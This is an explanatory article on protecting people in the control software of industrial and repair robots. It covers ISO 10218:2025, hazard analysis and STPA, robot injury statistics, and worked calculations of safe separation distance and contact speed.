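# Building protection of people into the software of manufacturing and repair robots

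## How robot control software is organised and where people come into it

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that does factory work such as welding, painting, machining and assembly. Many of these arms are strong enough to break bones, and an arm without extra sensors cannot detect a person in its path, so it can strike people, trap them against a bench or drop a load on them. Factories traditionally fence off the arm, but a fence doesn't protect people who have to work next to it or technicians who have to go inside to repair it. Much of their protection has to come from the control software, which limits where the arm can go, how fast it can move and how hard it can press, and stops it when necessary.

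Most of this work is based on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, published in February 2025, defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more programmable axes, on a fixed base or a mobile platform, together with its control system and whatever people use to program it. A robot system is the robot plus a gripper or other tool and the sensors the tool needs. A robot application also includes the workpieces, the surrounding machinery and the task program (the instructions that tell the robot what job to do and in what order). A robot cell is one or more applications plus the fences, sensors and protected floor space around them. These distinctions matter later because an arm that is harmless on its own can be dangerous once it is fitted with a tool.

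### One order through the gearbox cell

For example, in a factory cell that makes gearboxes, a robot arm lifts a cast housing, sets it over the gears and drives in eight screws. A worker stands at the same bench, within the arm's reach, loading gear sets and taking away finished gearboxes. Once a week a technician services the arm up close with the guards open, sometimes deliberately moving its joints.

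The day starts with the production planner, the software that sets what the factory makes and when. It releases an order for 240 gearboxes, due by the end of the shift. The planner works with quantities, due times and free machines. It contains no geometry and no representation of the worker's hands.

The order calls up a task program. In this one, the robot fetches a housing, places it, moves the screwdriver to the first hole, drives the screw to a set torque, repeats that for the other seven holes and waits for the worker to clear the bench. Each step specifies a position and a tool action, often with a speed. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes a common format for exchanging data between machines, uses the term "task control" for the engine that loads and runs such programs.

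The motion controller turns "move to the first hole" into a path, and the path into an angle for every joint. Many times a second it compares the measured angles with the intended ones and adjusts the motor currents to close the gap. The screwdriver may jam against a housing that is two millimetres out of place, or a person's hand may block it. Both obstacles produce the same gap between intended and measured position, and the controller responds only to that gap, so it may push harder unless someone has set a limit.

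The safety controller runs alongside these three layers and plays no part in building gearboxes. Its hardware and software are separate from the production software. It has its own inputs, such as a laser scanner that sweeps the floor and a switch on the service gate, and its own connection to the brakes and the motor power. When the scanner detects something too close to the arm, the safety controller slows or stops the arm, whatever the task program is commanding. A planner fault that releases an order during the weekly service should therefore cause nothing worse than an error message, provided somebody has configured the safety controller for this cell and for servicing as well as production.

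Keeping the safety-related parts of a robot cell's control system separate from the rest is a design choice. ISO (2023), in its standard on these parts, also allows them to be an integral part of the machine's control system.

These layers contain distances, speeds, forces and times, and none contains anything like the first of Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot may not injure a human being. People in several organisations chose all of these values. The factory's planning staff change the orders daily. The integrator, the firm that combines the robot, its tool, its workpieces and its guards into a working installation, usually writes the first task program and sets up the safety controller. The factory's own programmers then edit the task program for years. The robot's built-in software belongs to its maker. The OPC Foundation, following an ISO definition, describes it as software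 that usually exists before installation and that only the manufacturer can modify afterwards. Each of these people can do their own part properly without anyone having examined the whole system.

The 2025 standard also distinguishes between the operator and the user, two roles that are easy to confuse. An operator is a person who performs tasks with the robot, while the user is the organisation responsible for running it (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). The worker at the bench and the technician are both operators. The factory is the user, and if it builds the cell itself, it is also the integrator.

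### Harm, hazard, risk and the functions that reduce it

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard for machines, defines the basic terms. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In the gearbox cell, the tip of the screwdriver is a hazard and a punctured hand is the harm. Moving the screwdriver behind a locked gate greatly reduces the risk, but the hazard remains. Scrapped gearboxes do not count as harm because the standard does not cover damage to property.

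Under the same document, designers must assume that any hazard they leave alone will eventually hurt someone, even if it has never done so before. The document also covers hazards that appear only unexpectedly, such as when a machine starts up because power returns after a cut or because gravity pulls on an unsupported part. A technician with an arm inside the mechanism may encounter these hazards even if the worker at the bench never does.

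A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure can immediately raise the risk to people. The scanner's stop is a safety function of the cell because its failure leaves the worker unprotected beside a moving arm, whereas a failure of the screwdriver's torque measurement only leads the factory to ship loose gearboxes. According to *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, a complete definition of a safety function includes the triggering event, the required reaction, the safe state that reaction is meant to reach, and the required performance level. For the scanner, the trigger is a person entering the monitored area, the reaction is braking, and the safe state is an arm at rest with its power off. Performance level (PL) grades how reliably a safety function works, from a to e, with e the highest.

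The scanner triggers a protective stop, which automatically halts the robot to protect a person and normally keeps the task program's place so that work can resume. A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action, typically pressing a red button. ISO intends the emergency stop to limit damage to the machine and the work in progress as well as danger to people.

A robot's safe state deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because stopping the robot and cutting its power can leave or create hazards. The OPC Foundation defines the safe state as "a defined state of the robot which is free of hazards", and for an arm on a fixed base designers usually take that to be standstill with power removed. But if the gripper opens when the power goes, the arm can drop a casting on somebody's foot. If the arm stops on a finger, the finger stays trapped. A walking robot falls over without power.

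Validation means showing, by test and analysis, that the installed system protects people in actual use. This is stricter than checking that the system meets its specification. For example, a scanner may stop the arm exactly as specified but fail to protect a worker who leans over the bench, above the scanned area, because it is quicker than walking round.

### What ISO 10218:2025 covers

ISO 10218 applies all this to robots. It has two parts, both revised in 2025 from 2011 editions. Part 1 is for robot makers and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) is for integrators and covers the completed application and cell, from design to disposal. Its requirements for protecting operators extend beyond production to commissioning, programming, maintenance and repair, when people get closest to the machinery.

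Hartmann and colleagues compared the old and new texts chapter by chapter. They count 81 defined terms in the revised Part 1, up from 38, and find that its core chapter on design is about three times as long as before. They describe the 2011 text as mainly mechanical. The new text adds software limits on motion, the setting of safety parameters, communication between controllers, and cybersecurity.

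Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. A robot is Class I only if its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its tool cannot travel faster than 250 mm/s, and its maximum force is no more than 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. All others are Class II. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, stress that these figures refer to what the arm can physically do, before any limit in its software or safety functions. An arm with 25 kg of moving parts is therefore Class II even if software limits it to 200 mm/s. Almost any arm on wheels is also Class II, because the moving base counts towards the mass. IBF Solutions, in *The new standards for industrial robots*, expects the vast majority of robots to be Class II and gives September 2026 as the date of the standard's formal recognition under EU machinery law.

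Class I is meant to ease the requirements on makers of very weak robots, whose safety functions may meet a lower performance level. Ferraro and colleagues argue that an integrator who uses a Class I robot for a riskier job has to make up the missing reliability, either inside the robot or with separate protective devices, and that the standard gives little guidance on which Class I designs make that easy.

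Until 2025, the rules for people and robots sharing a space were mostly in a separate 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on force, pressure and speed. ISO has now moved most of its requirements into Part 2 and dropped the phrase "collaborative robot", which manufacturers still use, usually shortened to "cobot". In the new text, only an application can be collaborative. A collaborative task is any part of the robot's sequence in which the application and an operator are inside the same protected space, and an application is collaborative if it contains at least one such task. In the gearbox cell, the robot is performing a collaborative task when it drives screws while the worker loads the next gear set, but not when it fetches housings from a caged rack behind the arm, although both belong to the same program.

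This change of wording seems right, because the same robot pushing with the same force can exert very different pressures depending on the area of contact. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 N over 0.5 cm² gives 100 N/cm², which is below the onset of pain in the University of Mainz measurements they cite. Through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 cm², the same force gives 500 N/cm². ISO makes a similar point about loads by contrasting a small, hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues.

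The standard recognises three capabilities that support collaborative tasks. In hand-guided control, a person steers the arm by holding it. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below limits for each part of the body. The older rules treated merely stopping while someone is present as a form of collaboration, but the standard no longer does.

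Both parts of the standard exclude medical and healthcare robots, military and police robots, underwater and space robots, consumer products, machines that lift or carry people, and service robots in places open to the public. The standard is written for workplaces where the only people near the robot are working adults. It also excludes the hazards of certain surroundings, including nuclear sites, explosive atmospheres and underground workings. When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, the standard covers the arm but not the hazards of driving it around, so a designer of mobile manipulators or humanoids cannot rely on this standard alone.

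### Making, mending, and building other robots

ISO's definitions apply to a robot application whatever its purpose, but protecting people differs in practice depending on whether the robot makes products, maintains and repairs equipment, or builds and repairs other robots.

The gearbox cell makes products, and its movements repeat. The integrator can find out where the worker stands and what they reach for. Surprises tend to come during the weekly service or when the product changes.

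A robot that maintains or repairs equipment, such as a mobile arm that replaces worn rollers on a conveyor, works in much less predictable conditions. The conveyor may have broken in a way nobody foresaw. A spring or a raised load may still hold energy, and the robot may have to remove a guard that was protecting people from the conveyor. ISO's examples of applications include assembly, painting and inspection but not repair, though they are only examples. ISO's exclusions also matter more for repair robots, because a flooded tunnel or a reactor hall is a place where an operator would rather send a machine than a person.

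Some robots build or repair other robots. For example, an arm might fit a new brake to the shoulder joint of another arm. In this case the workpiece has safety functions of its own, and the brake is part of one. A badly fitted brake may hurt nobody in the repair cell but let the repaired arm fall on someone in a different factory months later, where neither the operator nor the local integrator caused the mistake.

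In all three cases, designers first list the hazards to people. They then calculate safe distances, speeds and forces, choose which part of the software enforces these limits, and check each movement against them. After that, they have to account for the planners and learned models that send the robot commands, keep the limits intact through maintenance and repair, and show by testing that the finished installation is safe enough.

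## From "do not harm people" to a list of hazards

When a factory robot injures somebody, reporters often bring up the science-fiction author Isaac Asimov. Fortune (2023), for example, described a 2021 injury at a Tesla factory as a breach of the first of his three laws of robotics, which he drew up in 1940 with his editor John W. Campbell. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The other two laws require robots to obey people and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. The First Law would be hard to write into software. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats Asimov's stories as thought experiments in controlling machines and makes fairly clear what a programmer would have to supply before the law could run.

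### What the First Law leaves to the programmer

The programmer would need a test for whether something is human. Clarke notes that a maker could describe human beings to a robot by skin colour, height or accent, and the law would then protect only the people who matched. Factory engineers mostly avoid having to write a rule about who counts as a person. The laser scanner in the gearbox cell registers anything solid that blocks its beam, so the arm stops for a trolley as well as for a leg. The extra stops reduce production somewhat.

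Harm is harder to define. In one story, a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. In another, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, causing a small injury while preventing a much larger one. A programmer would need a scale for comparing these harms, which the First Law does not provide.

Even with a definition of harm, the software would have to predict the consequences of each movement. In one of Asimov's murders, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and a second, which has no information about the chemical, serves it. Factories divide work similarly, so a robot driving screws into a gearbox has no data on whether the gearbox will end up in a hoist with someone underneath. Predictions are also uncertain. Almost any movement near a person carries some risk, so a robot that followed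 the law literally would hardly move. Clarke finds the stories inconsistent on how to weigh a likely bruise against an unlikely death. The calculation also takes time, and an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm during a calculation that lasts a tenth of a second.

The phrase "through inaction" has no obvious boundary. Read literally, it would require the arm to leave the gearboxes and help anyone in danger within range of its sensors. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep "rescuing" people from short, fairly harmless exposures to gamma rays, so officials remove the inaction half of the law. A robot could then let go of a heavy weight above someone, because it is fast enough to catch it, but the law would no longer require it to do so. Real robot cells have the same problem when stopping the robot drops a casting or leaves a finger trapped. Designers can't leave out the duty to act, but they can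 narrow it to specific requirements, such as a gripper that holds its load without power and a joint that people can push back by hand.

Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories refute Asimov's original idea, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Clarke also had to add several laws to make the stories consistent, including one that forbids a robot to help build another robot unless the laws bind the new one too. His conclusion about rules seems too broad. Asimov himself said that his laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots, and they leave all the judgment to the robot. A rule such as "the arm stays below 250 mm/s while the gate is open" requires no judgment from the robot, so the stories are good evidence against rules like Asimov's but provide little evidence about speed limits.

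### Who has the duty, and what the principle is still good for

Another approach is to address the rule to people. The first of the Murphy-Woods laws, a 2009 alternative to Asimov's, forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. This matches product law, under which an owner or maker, but not a robot, can be liable for an injury. It also suits a cell in which several organisations set the limits. *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that both Asimov's laws and the Murphy-Woods laws assume a robot that can make moral decisions. The objection has some force against the second Murphy-Woods law, which requires robots to respond to people in ways appropriate to their roles. It doesn't apply to the first, which places no demands on the robot.

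Neither version will run as code, but the principle can still serve as an aim. Clarke explores using the laws as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain robots, and designers can derive requirements from such an aim step by step. In the gearbox cell, the aim is that people must not come to harm. The arm therefore must not crush the worker's hand between a housing and the bench, so it must be at rest before a hand can get under the housing. This means the safety controller must stop the arm within a set time after a hand crosses a light beam at the edge of the bench, and a technician can measure how long the arm takes to stop.

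Each step is easier to check than the one before but covers less. A robot cell can pass every test at the final step and still injure somebody through a hazard that was never listed. Designers therefore have to keep going back to the original aim of not harming people to look for hazards they have left out.

### Building the list

Hazard analysis fills in the middle of that chain, usually as a table with one row for each hazard.

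Designers first list the tasks, including those that nobody is supposed to do. For the gearbox cell, these include loading gears, removing gearboxes, picking up a dropped screw, freeing a jammed housing, wiping the scanner window, teaching the arm new positions and the weekly service. They then write down who may be present for each task, such as a cleaner on the night shift or somebody on their first day. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) traced 114 of 1,076 injury claims to temporary-employment agencies, and 98 of those 114 people were working in factories.

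For each task, the designers list everything that could cause harm. The Texas Department of Insurance offers a short starting list: machinery that strikes or traps people, high-voltage power, and non-routine jobs such as setting up, testing, repairing and cleaning. Longer checklists add heat, noise, sharp edges, stored energy and awkward postures.

Hazard lists vary a good deal between assessments. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined three real assessments from large Korean electronics manufacturers. In one cell, people loaded camera modules less than two metres from an unfenced robot, and the company used ISO's criteria to list 27 hazards, 21 of them mechanical. Another cell machined mould cores with electrical discharges, with people less than 1.5 metres from the robot. The assessors used a Korean checklist and found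 ten hazards, none of them electrical. The cells differ, so the totals don't show which method is better, but the absence of electrical hazards from the second list looks like an omission.

Designers then rate each hazard. ISO's standard on safety-related control systems includes a graph with two options for each of three factors:

- **Severity** is slight if the injury normally heals, and serious if it normally doesn't or if it kills.
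- **Exposure** is frequent if people meet the hazard more than once every 15 minutes or for more than a twentieth of the operating time.
- **Avoidability** depends on whether a person could notice the danger and get clear.

A serious injury with frequent exposure and little chance of escape requires performance level e. Rare exposure and a real chance of escape each lower the requirement by one grade, and a slight injury lowers it by two. Some methods use finer scales. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* starts its severity scale at level 1, for an operator who is startled but unhurt, and separates injuries that need treatment from those that don't. Finer levels help designers decide what to fix first, though they can suggest more precision than the data supports.

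The last step is to choose measures against the hazards. Under ISO's general machinery standard, designers first try to remove a hazard by changing the design, then add guards or safety functions, and only then rely on warnings, training and protective equipment. In the camera-module cell, 20 of the 27 hazards needed immediate action, and Lee and colleagues give protective equipment as their example. Some protective equipment doesn't address the hazard, as goggles don't protect a finger from a gripper. Designers then have to go through the table again, because a measure can create a new hazard.

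### Unsafe commands when nothing has failed

Many hazard analyses work out what happens if each part of a machine breaks. This can miss accidents in which every part works as specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such accidents.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of every person and program that gives commands, what each one controls and what information comes back. For each command, they work through four cases: it is missing when needed; it is given when dangerous; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it ends too soon or goes on too long. Finally, they look for ways a working system could produce each dangerous case.

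The command to resume after a protective stop is dangerous if the worker's hand is still under the housing. Suppose the scanner covers a strip of floor in front of the bench, and the worker steps across it to reach a dropped gear. The scanner then detects nobody, so the task program resumes while the worker is standing beside the arm. The scanner, the safety controller and the task program have all met their specifications. The analysts would add a requirement that the arm restart only after somebody presses a button, placed where that person can see the whole bench and where nobody inside the work area can reach it.

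The command to stop needs the same treatment. It is dangerous if it comes late or while the arm is pressing on a finger.

STPA does not produce probabilities or performance levels, so designers still need to rate its findings. The results also depend on what the diagram includes. If the analysts leave out the production planner because it seems unrelated to safety, they will not examine what happens when it releases an order during the weekly service.

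### Four rows for the gearbox cell

The table below applies both methods to the gearbox cell. The ratings describe the cell before anyone has added protection.

| Task and person | Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Chance of escape | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker loads gears as the arm lowers a housing | Clamping: hand crushed against the bench | Serious | Frequent | Low | Arm at rest before a hand can get under the housing (PL e) |
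| Worker stands at the bench as the arm carries a housing | Dropped part: casting lands on a foot | Serious | Frequent | Low | Gripper that needs power to open; path away from the worker |
| Technician services the arm with the guards open | Unexpected start-up: arm strikes or traps the technician | Serious | Rare | Low | Power locked off; no restart while the gate is open (PL d) |
| Customer uses the finished gearbox | Defective product: loose screws let it fail under load | Depends on its use | Unknown | Low | Torque check on every screw; no release without a full record |

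In the first row, a worker filling an order for 240 gearboxes in an eight-hour shift has their hands near a descending housing every two minutes, which counts as frequent. Many robots on sale have safety functions rated only at PL d, so a requirement of PL e may force a change in the layout. The integrator could instead reduce the requirement to PL d by lowering the housing slowly enough for the worker to pull away. That only works if the safety controller enforces the slow speed. If the speed is set only in the task program, a programmer trying to save two seconds per gearbox can raise it.

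The measure in the first row makes the hazard in the second row more likely. Each time a protective stop cuts the power, the gripper may let go, so "remove power" is an unsafe command in STPA's terms. The best remedy is mechanical, such as a spring that holds the gripper shut. This needs no performance level, because the gripper keeps hold of the casting without relying on a control function.

A technician who services the arm for one hour in a 40-hour week is exposed to unexpected start-up for a fortieth of the operating time. This counts as rare exposure, so the required level falls to d. The arm could start because the planner releases an order, a jam clears and the program resumes, or a colleague presses the reset button without looking inside. Locking off the power prevents start-up in all three cases, but it isn't possible when the technician has to move the joints under power.

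The last row is the easiest to leave out because the screwdriver's torque measurement is not a safety function of the cell. But a fault in that measurement may be the most dangerous fault in the factory for the customer under the hoist. STPA includes this row only if the analysts listed injury to the product's users among the losses at the start.

### How robots have injured people

Accident records help engineers check a list of hazards drawn up at a desk. The first person killed by a robot in the United States was Robert Williams, at a Ford casting plant in Michigan in 1979. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that an arm that retrieved parts struck him and kept working, and that nobody found him for another 30 minutes. The arm evidently had no working input that detected a person.

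Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the written descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and read each match. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 of the 41, the robot was moving under its own power when it hit the person.

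The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 cases. Seventeen of those specify the work, and in 12 of these it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. An assessor could easily leave such brief interruptions off a list of tasks. Maintenance appears in 16 of the 22 deaths from 2005 onwards, compared with eight of the 19 before, but the later descriptions are fuller, which may explain the increase. Layne thinks he undercounted, because the census had no code for robots and his search would have missed a report that used only the word "manipulator".

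*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers injuries that people survive, using severe injury reports from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator. Employers must file these reports when an injury leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye, but reports from states that run their own safety programmes are mostly missing. The paper identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

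Sanders and colleagues also sorted the reports by task and cause. They concluded that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities, which supports the first row of the gearbox table. A scanner that detects legs at floor level does little to protect fingers on the bench. The researchers also call for more detailed reports.

Lee and colleagues collected 369 robot accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019. The robot caught or crushed somebody in 52% of them and collided with somebody in 36%. They assign 46% of the accidents to operation, 43% to maintenance and 11% to installation or preparation. The "operation" accidents mostly involved abnormal work, such as picking out a stray object without properly stopping the robot. This is consistent with the view of a standards official, quoted in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*,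 that serious injuries during production are very unlikely. Both accounts suggest that the danger comes when somebody interrupts the normal cycle.

Lee and colleagues classify the direct cause of 237 of the 369 accidents as unsafe behaviour and recommend that risk assessments cover operators' personal traits. This seems the wrong lesson for a designer. If people keep reaching in without stopping the robot, recording the hazard as "worker clears a jam with the arm live" is more useful than recording carelessness, because the assessor can then specify an easier way to stop the robot or a feeder that jams less.

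The newest figures, from Suresh and colleagues, include minor injuries and look quite different. About 85% of the 1,076 Ohio claims involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Contact with objects accounted for 58% of claims, overexertion for 21%, and falls, slips and trips for 11% of claims but almost 30% of costs. In 202 claims the robot had no power at the time, so no stop function could have helped. The researchers class three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but that category includes ordinary welding and material handling, and the claims go back to 2001, so the figure doesn't mean that cobots caused three-quarters of the injuries.

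### Why there is no rate per robot-hour

To calculate an injury rate, researchers would need the number of injuries and the number of hours robots ran near people. The injury counts by Layne and by Sanders and colleagues are incomplete, and neither source has the hours. Factories don't report to a national register how long their robots run, or how long they run with somebody inside the fence.

This limits what anyone can conclude from trends. Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that each robot has become less deadly, but worldwide sales are a poor substitute for hours worked in American factories. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped. But they lacked reliable employee numbers and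 could not calculate rates, so a shrinking insured workforce could also explain the fall.

Some researchers have calculated an injury rate, but per worker. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* reports a study of US workplaces from 2005 to 2011, in which 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. A designer can't use this result to judge how safe a repair is, because a robot that takes over heavy pressing work can prevent many injuries and still be dangerous to the technician who repairs it.

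A single rate per robot-hour would be misleading anyway, since it would average long hours of fenced production with short spells of close work. Suppose that all the robots in Layne's data were like the gearbox cell, with one hour in 40 spent on service. Since 24 of the 41 deaths happened during service, an hour of service would be about 55 times as deadly as an hour of production. Even if service took one hour in ten, the ratio would still be about 13. The rating graph nevertheless lowers the required performance level when exposure is rare, so a designer who follows it should not take the d in the third row to mean that servicing is less dangerous.

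### Harms that resist a numerical limit

Software limits suit crushing and impact because designers can relate these injuries to something measurable at the robot, such as force or distance. Other harms, such as fear, have no such measurement. Someone working beside an arm that repeatedly stops just short of their face may be frightened all day without the robot breaking any limit. The hybrid severity scale puts a startled operator at the lowest level, with no health consequences. That may be right for one scare, but the scale doesn't account for the effect of hundreds.

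Strain builds up over months. Lee and colleagues left out hearing loss, skin conditions and vibration injuries because the data were too hard to get. A safety controller can't enforce exposure limits for noise and vibration on its own, because a person's dose also depends on the other machines they work with. Overexertion, which accounts for a fifth of the Ohio claims, includes back strains from loading parts by hand, a task outside the robot's control. Injuries from the pace of work depend partly on how fast the planner releases orders.

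Clarke also counts lost jobs and lost self-respect among the harms robots can do. These fall outside ISO's definition, and no speed or force setting would prevent them. The designers can at least add a row to the table for fear and strain, and assign a named person to ask the workers about both after they have worked beside the arm for a month.

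## Calculating safe distance, speed and force

The first row of the gearbox table requires the arm to be at rest before the worker's hand can get under the housing. To turn that into a setting for the safety controller, the integrator calculates how far away the worker must be when the arm begins to stop. If the job keeps the worker closer than that, the integrator instead calculates how fast the arm may be moving when it touches them. Part 2 of the 2025 robot standard covers both calculations. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the distance formulas are in its Annex L and the procedure for measuring contact force is in Annex N.

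### Adding up the separation distance

Suppose a person walks straight towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The sensor and the safety controller take 0.15 s to react. The arm then brakes at 2.5 m/s², which takes another 0.4 s. The gap between them has to cover four distances:

- the person's approach, at 1.6 m/s for the full 0.55 s: 0.88 m
- the arm's travel while the system reacts: 0.15 m
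- the arm's travel while it brakes: 0.20 m
- an allowance for sensor error and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it: 0.25 m

The total distance is 1.48 m, based on the settings that Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used for a UR10e arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. More than half of it comes from the person, who keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes.

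*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the same sum for any speed:

S = K(R + v/a) + vR + v²/(2a) + C

S is the protective separation distance, K the person's speed, R the reaction time, v the robot's speed towards the person, a its braking rate and C the allowance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) splits the allowance into the reach of a hand, the error in the person's measured position and the error in the robot's position.

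In operation, the safety controller usually has a measured distance and needs the highest speed that is still safe. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, give the formula solved for speed, which rearranges to:

v = √(K² + (aR)² + 2a(S − C)) − aR − K

The table shows the results for the example, and for the same arm with the reaction time doubled.

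| Distance to the person | Highest speed, 0.15 s reaction | Highest speed, 0.30 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.10 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Arm must be at rest | at 0.49 m | at 0.73 m |

A technician can easily double the reaction time by accident, for example by setting the scanner to ignore an object until several sweeps have registered it, so that dust no longer halts the arm. If nobody recalculates, the arm still runs at 1.02 m/s with a person 1.5 m away. During the extra 0.15 s, the arm and the person come 0.39 m closer together, which is more than the allowance. Nobody would notice this in production, because the arm still stops whenever someone walks in. The delay shows up only if somebody measures the time from when a test object enters the field until the arm is at rest.

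The assumed walking speed is another weak point. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that designers use 1.6 m/s when the system doesn't measure the person's speed. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.65 m in the 0.55 s the example arm takes to stop, and would reach the arm while it was still moving.

The stopping time and stopping distance also have to be consistent with each other. *Proximity Perception* calculates a safe distance of 0.236 m, before any allowance for the sensor, for a robot with a top speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. But a robot that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 ms travels 250 mm, which would raise the result to 0.436 m. An integrator should therefore take both values from the same test, with the heaviest load and the arm stretched out. The formula also applies only to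 machines that can stand still wherever they stop, which a walking humanoid may not be able to do.

### Fixed scanner fields

Many cells don't measure the distance to a person continuously. Instead, a scanner watches a fixed area and reports whether anything is in it. The integrator can then use the shorter formula associated with ISO 13855, the standard on positioning such devices:

S = K × T + C

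T is the whole time from detection to standstill, which is 0.55 s for the arm at 1 m/s, so S is 1.13 m. The integrator measures S from the nearest point the arm can reach, including the 0.35 m it may travel before it stops. If the integrator measured from the arm's position at the moment of detection instead, the distance would have to be 1.48 m to include that travel.

An allowance of 0.25 m is also too small for a scanner near the floor. A worker whose legs are just outside the field can lean over it and reach most of a metre further. An allowance of 0.85 m raises the safe distance to 1.73 m.

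Integrators often put a second field around the first. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot runs at full speed while a person is in the green area, slows down when they enter the yellow area and stops when they enter the red area.

The best size for the stopping field depends partly on where people walk. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied this in two working factory cells. A large field lets the arm move fast, but people passing by keep entering it and stopping the arm. A small field causes fewer stops, but the arm must move more slowly or brake harder, and a heavy load may rule out harder braking. The researchers used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts, replayed those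 paths against different fields and counted the stops each field would have caused. In one cell they proposed reducing the separation distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

Each field must still satisfy the separation formula at its own speed limit, even where people rarely go. The engineer uses the recordings only to choose between fields that meet this requirement. The camera isn't connected to the safety controller, so a tracking error can slow production but can't leave anyone unprotected. The companies were still reluctant to change a layout that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

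### When contact is allowed

Under these formulas, the gearbox arm would have to stay still all day if a worker's hands were always 40 cm away, but power and force limiting lets the arm keep moving.

The limits for each part of the body depend on the type of contact. In quasi-static contact, the arm traps part of the body against something and keeps pressing. In transient contact, the body part can recoil and the contact lasts less than half a second. The transient limit is usually twice the quasi-static one, except for the skull, forehead and face, where the two limits are equal (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

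Force and pressure have separate limits. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists ISO's quasi-static values for 29 points on the body. Every point on the hand has a force limit of 140 N. The pressure limit is 260 N/cm² for the palm and 190 or 200 N/cm² for the back of the hand, depending on whether the hand is dominant. The screwdriver tip would exceed the pressure limit first, while a broad plate would exceed the force limit first, so designers have to check both.

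The force peaks within a fraction of a second, often before the arm has had time to react, so designers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are those of the robot and the body part, and the spring is the soft tissue. When a moving arm meets a hand at rest, the spring compresses until arm and hand are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its highest, and the energy stored in the spring is ½mv². Here v is the speed at impact and m is a combined mass, given by 1/m = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body part). A spring of stiffness k compressed with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at contact:

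v = F / √(km)

Some derivations assume that the collision is inelastic, with no bounce. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because any bounce comes after the force has peaked.

### One hand and one sharp edge

Suppose the gearbox arm has 16 kg of moving parts and carries a 3 kg screwdriver. ISO's approximation takes half the moving mass plus the load, which gives 11 kg. *ISO/TS 15066* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) gives the published values for a hand as a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The combined mass is 0.57 kg. At the transient limit of 280 N, the tissue may absorb 0.52 J, roughly the energy of a 100 g apple after a half-metre fall. The highest allowed speed is therefore 1.36 m/s.

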